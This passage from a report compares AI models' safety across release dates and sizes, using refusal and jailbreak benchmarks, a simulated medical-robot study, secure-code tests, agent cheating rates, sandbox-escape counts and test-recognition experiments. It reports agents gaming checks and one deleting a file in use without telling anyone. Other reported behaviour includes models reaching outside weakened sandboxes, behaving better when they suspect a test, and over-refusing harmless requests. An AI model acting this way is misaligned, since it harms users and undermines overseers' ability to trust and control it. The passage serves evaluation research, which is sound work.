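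Across twenty models, recognising harmless behaviour had almost no relationship with general ability, although a sample of nine had suggested that it was mostly a matter of ability. The apparent trade-off in the second row, between judging well and behaving well, also disappeared in the larger sample. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, so the larger samples don't settle those questions either.

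Some relationships between benchmarks were stable. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is what we would expect if willingness to refuse is a real and fairly consistent trait. The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench fits this too. But refusal is a weak predictor of how a model will behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios.

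Models with similar general knowledge also scored very differently depending on their developer. In those scenarios, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Among eight OpenAI models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave better, with a correlation of 0.59. Among four Mistral models, the ranking by behavior was the exact reverse of the ranking by knowledge. These groups are too small to establish a rule for either company, but they are a good reason to include developer effects in a forecast. Whether scale predicts safety therefore depends on the benchmark, and a regulator would need to check again as new models come out.

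## Do newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably than larger ones?

Newer models tend to refuse harmful requests more reliably than older ones, and larger open-weight models more reliably than smaller ones. In the most direct comparison, release date has a slightly stronger effect than size, but the difference could be due to chance. The trend also has many exceptions, including some well-known models from 2025 and 2026.

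### Harmful orders to a medical robot

Nakao and Takemoto made the direct comparison, testing 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The model received a description of the room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take and one harmful instruction, such as to ignore an alarm or give one patient another's medication. It could refuse or send the robot commands, and a simple program replied as if the robot had carried them out.

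The test used 270 instructions, 30 for each of nine kinds of harm. GPT-5.4 judged each response, counting it as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. Violation rates averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

| Models | Predictor | Rank correlation with violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | Release date | −0.61 |
| 26 closed | Release date | −0.40 |
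| 46 open-weight | Release date | −0.46 |
| 46 open-weight | Parameters | −0.36 |

The correlation with date is stronger across all the models than within either group, probably because the closed models in the sample tend to be both newer and safer. The fair comparison is therefore between correlations of −0.46 for date and −0.36 for size. With only 46 models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

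Nakao and Takemoto then put both predictors into one regression, using 45 open-weight models from four families:

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.130 × date − 0.105 × size + family effect + error

Release date and size (on a log scale) are measured in standard deviations from the sample average. A model of average date and size would have a violation rate of about 69%. A release date one standard deviation later lowers the rate by 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 17.6), and a size one standard deviation larger lowers it by 10.5 points (5.5 to 15.4).

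Both effects are clear in this sample, but their intervals overlap a great deal. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference is not evidence that date matters more than size. A second regression, on 12,150 individual responses, gave a similar result: a release date one standard deviation later halved the odds of a violation, and a one standard deviation increase in size cut them by 46%.

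We can convert these effects into rough minimums per year and per tenfold increase in size, because a standard deviation can't be much more than half the full range. The release dates span at most 28 months, so each year lowers the violation rate by at least about 11 points. The model sizes run from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, so a tenfold increase lowers the rate by at least about 7 points.

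### How far the result can be trusted

The effects of release date and developer are hard to separate in this regression. The study's 17 Llama models averaged 80.7%, and all were above 60%, even those with 70 billion parameters. They belong to the Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, which Meta released in 2024, so they are among the oldest models in the sample. The regression attributes their poor results to age and size, but the sample has no recent Llama models to show whether Meta's later models behave better.

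The published intervals are also probably too narrow, because the study includes 14 medical fine-tunes that aren't independent of the general models they are based on, such as Llama 3. Medical training lowered the violation rate by only 3.4 points on average, and the rate fell in seven of the 14 pairs.

Size here means parameter count. Newer models of a given size were usually trained with more compute, so some of the apparent effect of release date may be due to compute.

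The largest difference in the study is between closed and open-weight models. The median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. The regression left out all 26 closed models because their sizes aren't published, so the study doesn't show whether size or date better explains the behaviour of the safest models. But a closed model isn't necessarily safe, since the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a violation rate of 93.3%.

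Newer Claude and GPT models consistently had lower violation rates, but the trend was weaker or irregular among Gemini and Qwen models.

Larger models may refuse harmful requests more often partly because they are better at recognizing harm, even if they are no more willing to refuse. Models refused orders to steal or smash things more often than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device, which can look like ordinary instructions.

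### Do safer models simply refuse more?

To check whether low violation rates came from refusing everything, Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one, and measured how often models refused those. Models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and only one model, Llama 3.2 3B, refused more than half. This over-refusal had a correlation of −0.10 with violation rate, too small to distinguish from zero, so blanket refusal can't explain the general trend.

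Within two families, though, models that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between violation rate and over-refusal was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude models in the study, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions, more than earlier Claude models did. Some of Claude's improvement over time may therefore be extra caution. Google seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.4%, while later Gemini models refused far fewer. Given the correlation, those later models probably carried out somewhat more of the harmful instructions.

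*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) similarly found almost no correlation (−0.03) in ordinary chat between how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they produced harmful content. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

Their results for Llama look very different from those of the robot study. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of harmful chat prompts, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless ones. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the difference may arise because safety training on conversation doesn't carry over well when a model has to reply with commands in a fixed format. Models are fairly consistent in how strictly they refuse across chat benchmarks, but a regulator shouldn't assume that this consistency extends to models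 that operate equipment.

### Newer models that were easier to misuse

A newer or larger model can refuse harmful requests less reliably than an older or smaller one. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran automated attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models and measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

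| Model | Year | Parameters | Attack success rate | Success rate of unmodified harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 is newer and larger than Gemma 2, but attacks succeeded against it more often. The attack success rates are averages of only three runs per model. Every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but two equally vulnerable models would show a gap this clean one time in ten by chance, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. The judge is another weakness. A larger model checked 46 answers that the original judge had called harmful and agreed on 34.

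Attack success rates for some kinds of harm changed more than the averages did. For cybercrime, the rate rose from 47% in Gemma 2 to 83% in Gemma 3, then fell to 2% in Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 17% to 80%, then fell to 53%. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 can process images too, so Google may have fixed the problem, or the cause may have been something else in Gemma 3's training.

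Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for similar changes in models from four developers. They gave an older and a newer model from each developer the same 726 prompts, written by professional testers, and people rated how harmful the responses were.

| Developer | Older model | Harmful responses | Newer model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
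| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

The two developers with the safest models did worse with their newer models, and the other two did better. OpenAI's rate rose only for prompts that included images, from 9% to 27%. For text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused outright much less often than the older ones.

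These results seem to conflict with the robot study, in which newer Claude and GPT models did better. But one test used plain instructions and the other used prompts that skilled people had designed to get past a model's safety training, so a model could improve on the first and get worse on the second. The exact changes are also uncertain, because the number of human raters fell from 17 to 12 between the two rounds, and the paper elsewhere gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make the increases larger.

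A model can do worse than one released shortly before it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for the newer Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the still newer Fable 5.1. Among the riskiest tenth of real user prompts in *RAW* (2026), the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. Some of those prompts may have deserved an answer, so a higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, but a straight line based on release date can't capture changes this large and irregular.

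### Resistance to attack in older and newer models

Comparisons across more models do show overall improvement. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2023 to 2025 against 13 published attacks, using harmful goals from HarmBench. The average attack success rate was 55% for the four models they class as older and 37% for the six newer ones.

All of that improvement came from closed models. The four newer closed models averaged 25%, with OpenAI's o1-mini the lowest at 17%. The two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each averaged about 62%, but they are also by far the largest models in the study with public sizes. Llama 3 8B, which is older and far smaller, averaged 42%.

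The division into older and newer models is also questionable. Qwen2.5 7B counts as older and o1-mini as newer, but both came out in September 2024. Their average attack success rates were 57% and 17%, a gap that release date can't explain.

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so newer models might resist these attacks only because their developers had trained them on its questions. Xu and colleagues checked this in two ways:

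- They wrote a new set of harmful goals with little overlap with HarmBench. On HarmBench, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average attack success rate 40.2 points lower than Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On the new goals, the gap was 36.0 points.
- They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench itself. The average attack success rate of these two models on HarmBench fell from 60.0% to 32.1%, still well above the 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

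The first check is good evidence that the newer models hadn't just memorised the benchmark. The second is less reassuring, because exposure alone produced a drop about two thirds as large as the gap. Xu and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models improved almost as much on the new goals. This may be a mistake, because the published results for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new goals are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench across all 13 attacks.

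*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four Llama and eight GPT models against 11 attacks. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family. An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. By this standard, some small models did better than large ones simply because they couldn't follow the complicated prompts and gave confused or irrelevant answers.

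As with AgentHarm, counting a model as safe when it tries a harmful task and fails can hide some of the benefit of size. This probably matters less in the robot study, where most instructions were simple and small models often carried them out. If it did affect the results, the true effect of size on willingness to refuse would be somewhat larger than 10.5 points.

### The effect of size with and without safety training

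An experiment can come close to holding everything except model size constant, which leaderboard comparisons can't do. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, all with the same basic design and training text, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, where an attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

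Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller, and size made no difference on a task comparing word lengths.

Safety training changed this. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked the models and trained them on the attacks. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level of resistance, but more computing overall because each example takes more computing to process. They were also better at resisting attacks somewhat different from those in their training. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models the researchers tested,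 which Alibaba had already safety-trained, resistance to harmful requests rose steadily with size.

Only the last of these tests involved harmful requests, and misclassifying spam is different from helping with a crime. Still, the experiment offers a plausible explanation for the size effect among Nakao and Takemoto's models, nearly all of which had some safety training. Size helps a model learn from that training, so the effect of size should depend on how much safety training the developer did.

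Studies that compare models from different developers often find little effect of size, as we would expect if the developers' safety training differs. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found a correlation of −0.12 between size and attack success among nine large models, though with so few models only a very strong correlation could be distinguished from chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents, found little consistent relationship between resistance to attack and either capability or release date. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

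### Why the date carries information

Release date probably predicts refusals because safety training has improved and spread across the industry. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to models that reason about safety rules before they answer, more testing by outsiders, and several layers of safety training. None of these requires a noticeable increase in model size or total training compute. In one of Howe and colleagues' experiments, safety training that used 0.001% of a model's original training compute cut the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to under 10%. Two models with nearly the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to misuse.

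A model's release date may also reflect how its main training run was done. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests. The Qwen model refused 97.5%, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. One possible reason is that developers now filter harmful text out of the training data or add examples of safe behaviour to it. If these practices are spreading, newer base models will tend to refuse more.

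But a release date only indicates what developers typically do, and some do much less than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behavior was more alike within a model family than between families, even across several generations, although they had too few generations to establish this statistically. They also found that DeepSeek's R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.16% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, even though R1-7B is newer and has about as many parameters.

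## Do newer models write safer code and cheat less?

Newer models usually write more secure code than the models they replace, but they still leave many of their working programs open to attack. The evidence on cheating is more mixed. Some developers have cut cheating sharply from one model to the next, yet models released within a week of each other can cheat at very different rates. Low rates have also become harder to interpret, because the newest models often identify their tasks as possible tests.

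### Code that works and code that is secure

A program can do what its user asked and still let an attacker in. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in code from 32 models dated February 2024 to August 2026. The models belong to seven families, two closed (Google and OpenAI) and five open-weight (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). For each family, the researchers tested three successive generations of the flagship model, plus smaller models where the developer offered them.

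Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for 380,800 programs in total. The tasks come from the benchmark *CWEval* (2025) and cover five programming languages. Each task is an unfinished source file with a comment that describes what a function should do but doesn't mention security, and the model fills in the function. One set of tests checks whether the program works, and another runs it on the kind of input an attacker would send.

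Running both tests on the same program is important because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. *CWEval* describes a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write secure code. On separate benchmarks for function and security, the fine-tuned model looked much more secure than the original and no less capable. On the combined test, it produced fewer programs that were both working and secure than the original did, possibly because it had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

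The functionality-security gap is the difference between two success rates:

gap(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

Here func@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task gives a working program, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one gives a program that both works and is secure. If p of a model's 100 programs for a task work, then for that task:

func@k = 1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k)

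C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that none of the k programs works. The formula for func-sec@k is the same, except that p counts only the working programs that are also secure. Both rates are averages over all the tasks. With a single attempt, func@1 is p/100, and the gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 is the share of programs that work but are insecure.

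Suppose that 70 of an older model's 100 programs work, and 40 of those are secure. The gap is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A newer model writes 95 working programs out of 100, and 65 of those are secure. Its gap is also 0.30, even though it writes more working programs and more secure ones, and the insecure share of its working programs is 32% instead of 43%.

From Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked on a single attempt rose from 69% to 94%. The share that were also secure rose about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%, so the gap between the two barely changed.

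In all seven families, the newest flagship writes more secure code than the first one. None of them closes the gap, which with one attempt ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap has changed since its first generation. A negative number means the gap has narrowed.

| Family | Months from first to newest | Parameters in each generation | Change by the middle generation | Change by the newest generation |
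|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 | Undisclosed | −0.205 | −0.175 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 671 billion, 671 billion, 1.6 trillion | −0.011 | −0.094 |
| MiniMax | 5 | 230 billion, 230 billion, 428 billion | +0.010 | −0.056 |
| Qwen | 10 | 235 billion, 480 billion, 397 billion | +0.005 | −0.050 |
| Z.ai | 11 | 355 billion, 355 billion, 744 billion | −0.014 | −0.046 |
| Moonshot | 7 | 1 trillion in all three | +0.005 | −0.037 |
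| Google | 24 | Undisclosed | −0.065 | −0.027 |

By the middle generation, only Google and OpenAI show changes that are distinguishable from zero. By the newest generation, every developer except Google does. OpenAI's gap narrowed more than six times as much as Google's over about the same two years, so a forecast based on release date alone would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

Model size may matter too. DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax all kept their middle model the same size as their first, and the single-attempt gap hardly changed. It narrowed clearly only in the newest generation, when all three roughly doubled the number of parameters. But Moonshot narrowed its gap without adding parameters, and Qwen's newest flagship is smaller than the one before it. Santos de Moura and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek's middle model improved on its first when each had 50 attempts,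 although the two are the same size. These results can't separate the two effects, because each family has only a handful of models and every generation brought new data and training methods.

Progress within a family isn't steady either. The gap at 50 attempts widened in the middle generations of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, meaning there were more tasks for which those models wrote a working program at least once in 50 attempts but never a secure one.

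### Large and small models of the same generation

Comparing a flagship with its smaller sibling comes closer to holding the release date constant. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 such comparisons, using eleven pairs of models, each with one attempt and with 50. The gaps didn't differ significantly in 13 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash is six months newer, so newer training may have made up for its smaller size. The results look more like an effect of size when both models came out on the same day. At one attempt, the gap was 0.063 wider for GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.059 wider for the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash than for the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro.

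Even this isn't a general rule. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 had almost exactly the same gap as the 397-billion-parameter flagship that came out eight days earlier. But models with equal gaps don't always write equally secure code. The small GLM 4.7 Flash matched the gap of Z.ai's flagship only because it wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones.

### Weaknesses that return

Average security can improve while a particular weakness gets worse. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that is more vulnerable than their predecessors' to attacks that use up a computer's processing time. On one task, the older models' code searched for the user's text literally. The newest models' code treats the text as a regular expression, a search pattern, and an attacker can write one that takes extremely long to match. This solution is more general but also more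 dangerous, so greater ability may have made the code worse here.

Other weaknesses also returned. GPT-4o never wrote code that reads past the end of a block of memory, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes do. GPT-5.6 Luna writes less secure code than the older GPT-5 mini on more than half of the 16 most common weaknesses. Several of these weaknesses were tested with only one or two tasks, so the results for individual weaknesses are less reliable than the averages.

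Two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting, hardly improved anywhere. In log injection, a program copies a user's message into its log without removing line breaks, which an attacker can use to forge entries. HTTP response splitting is a similar mistake in the headers of a web page. Each takes a single step to fix, and GPT-5 took that step in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, so the problem isn't a lack of ability. Developers probably haven't trained models to do it.

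The programming language also makes a large difference. When programs had to check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm. Models tend to choose the easiest option that the language or the prompt offers, so a better library could make code safer without changing the model.

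### Smarter, but not safer?

Cannavale and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion earlier in 2026, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. They ran the same benchmark on four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The gap narrowed for GPT (from 0.360 to 0.144) and for Claude, but not significantly for Llama. They interpreted this as a divide between closed and open-weight models.

Santos de Moura and colleagues found no such divide between open-weight and closed models. The gap narrowed in all five of their open-weight families, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, has about the same gap as Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight one (0.28 and 0.296). The two studies probably disagree because Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier one. Even in that study, only one of the three families failed to get safer.

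The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The benchmark is older than most of the models, so its tasks may be in their training data. Also, only the later Google and OpenAI models reasoned before answering. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek narrowed its gap with three models that all ran without it.

### Cheating by agents

Agents can go wrong in more ways than a model that writes a single function. One is cheating, which researchers call reward hacking: the model satisfies the check on its work without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a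 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 12 November | 18.6% |

These four models came out within a week of each other, and the highest rate is more than 20 times the lowest. Release date can explain almost none of that difference. In the study of medical robots, violation rates fell by at least 11 percentage points a year, and even at twice that speed they would fall by less than half a point in six days.

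Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from the first half of November, cheated in 4.1% of runs. The two worst results were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's previous Flash model dates from August 13, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably at most about three months older than Gemini 4 Neon.

The developer is a much better guide than the release date. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, and developer effects also explained a good part of the variation in capability scores. Within a company, the date does seem to help somewhat. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. A regression with both developer and date might therefore predict the rates reasonably well, even though date alone does not.

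Small differences in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, may not really cheat more than GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%. A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways. On Gray Swan's test, the newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

Nobody outside the companies can test whether scale predicts cheating in this ranking, because the training compute figures for the closed models aren't public. The ranking includes four open-weight models, with cheating rates from 16.6% to 44.1%, but four is too few to fit a useful trend.

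Anthropic's own tests show an even larger fall within one company. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and counted how often models used files or passwords from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Nearly all the improvement came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, which fits a change in training better than gradual progress over time.

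### Why cheating rates are hard to compare

Other tests show no steady improvement. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking exercises and counted as cheating any shortcut that the rules banned or that went beyond the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no detectable trend across the three versions. The institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

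How much a model appears to cheat can depend heavily on the test. The news site Forkast reported that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks. The next version, Opus 4.7, cheated in 9.1% of AISI's runs, but most of that difference could come from the change of test.

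Cheating also depends on what other agents are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far lower than the rate when a company runs hundreds of them together.

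Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both miss cheating. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the model doesn't work well. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### When models recognise a test

Planted loopholes have a weakness of their own, because a model may recognise the trap. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured cheating rate is a mixture:

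measured rate = r × h + (1 − r) × u

Suppose an old model and a new one both cheat in 5% of the runs in which they suspect a test and in 40% of the others. If the old model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 90%, their measured cheating rates are 36.5% and 8.5%. The new model's measured rate is about three quarters lower, even though both models cheat equally often when they don't suspect a test.

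Some evidence suggests that the measured drop in cheating between model versions depends on whether the models are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment with a planted shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The apparent improvement between the two versions is therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.

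The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they fit other findings. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a larger set of planted traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited an accidental scoring flaw in an ordinary programming problem. peralice suspects that the two models are about equally willing to exploit weak scoring, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at noticing traps. The two models had identical rates on Gray Swan's test.

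*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse in the same situation outside a test, because it may not have acted on that suspicion.

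Anthropic's sandbox results are weak evidence that suspicion of being tested isn't the main reason models rarely reached outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, presumably including Opus 5.5, but both reached outside the sandbox at almost the same rate. If suspicion were the main reason, we would expect a larger difference. However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

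Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests, which complicates forecasts based on release date. The date coefficient in a regression would include both real improvement and better test recognition. Running each model with and without a line like peralice's would at least show how much its behaviour depends on knowing about the test. Without such a check, a regulator who extends the recent trend could underestimate how much the next model will cheat in deployment.

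## How well have forecasts from date and compute held up?

Forecasts based on release date have mostly underestimated how fast AI models would gain capabilities that matter for safety. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made one of the easiest forecasts to check, predicting how well AI agents would do on three tests in January 2026. The first, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. The second, Cybench, is a set of hacking exercises. The third, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

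### From a release date to a test score

The forecast had two steps:

general ability = c × release date + d

test score = σ(e × general ability + f)

The first equation is a straight line fitted to the frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. The second is an S-shaped curve fitted to all the models with scores on that test. General ability here means a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Many more models have an Elo rating than a Cybench score, so splitting the forecast in two lets the first step use more data.

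The researchers compared this method with five others. A forecast could start from training compute, replace the Elo rating with the first principal component of several benchmark scores, or predict the score directly, without either measure. They tested all six methods on 38 older models, predicting later scores from earlier ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

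| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The principal component gave the smallest error, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate it, and developers had largely stopped publishing training compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then performance from Elo rating. The ranking of methods by error is fairly weak evidence, because there were few frontier models and some test periods covered only two months. Quality of fit was not a clear reason to prefer date or compute either, since each explained more than 91% of the variation at the frontier.

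### What models actually scored

An agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The researchers made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned setups, except on RE-Bench, where they had no results from a highly tuned setup. The actual scores below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

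| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The best-setup forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, it was 0.40 too low. The best models had moved ahead of human experts, but the forecast put them well behind. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

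The simple-setup forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also much too low. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 76.8% in a test of many models with the same simple setup. That is 23 points above the forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus 4.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and the forecast didn't account for extra computing at the time of use. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their predictions too low.

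Even so, the forecasts were better than assuming no progress. The best scores around the start of 2025 were 72% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench and 0.61 on RE-Bench, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The equations also did about as well as people on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but people were far more accurate on RE-Bench. In a survey of 421 forecasters, the median predictions were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Some forecasters expected low Cybench scores because they thought developers would be reluctant to publish high ones.

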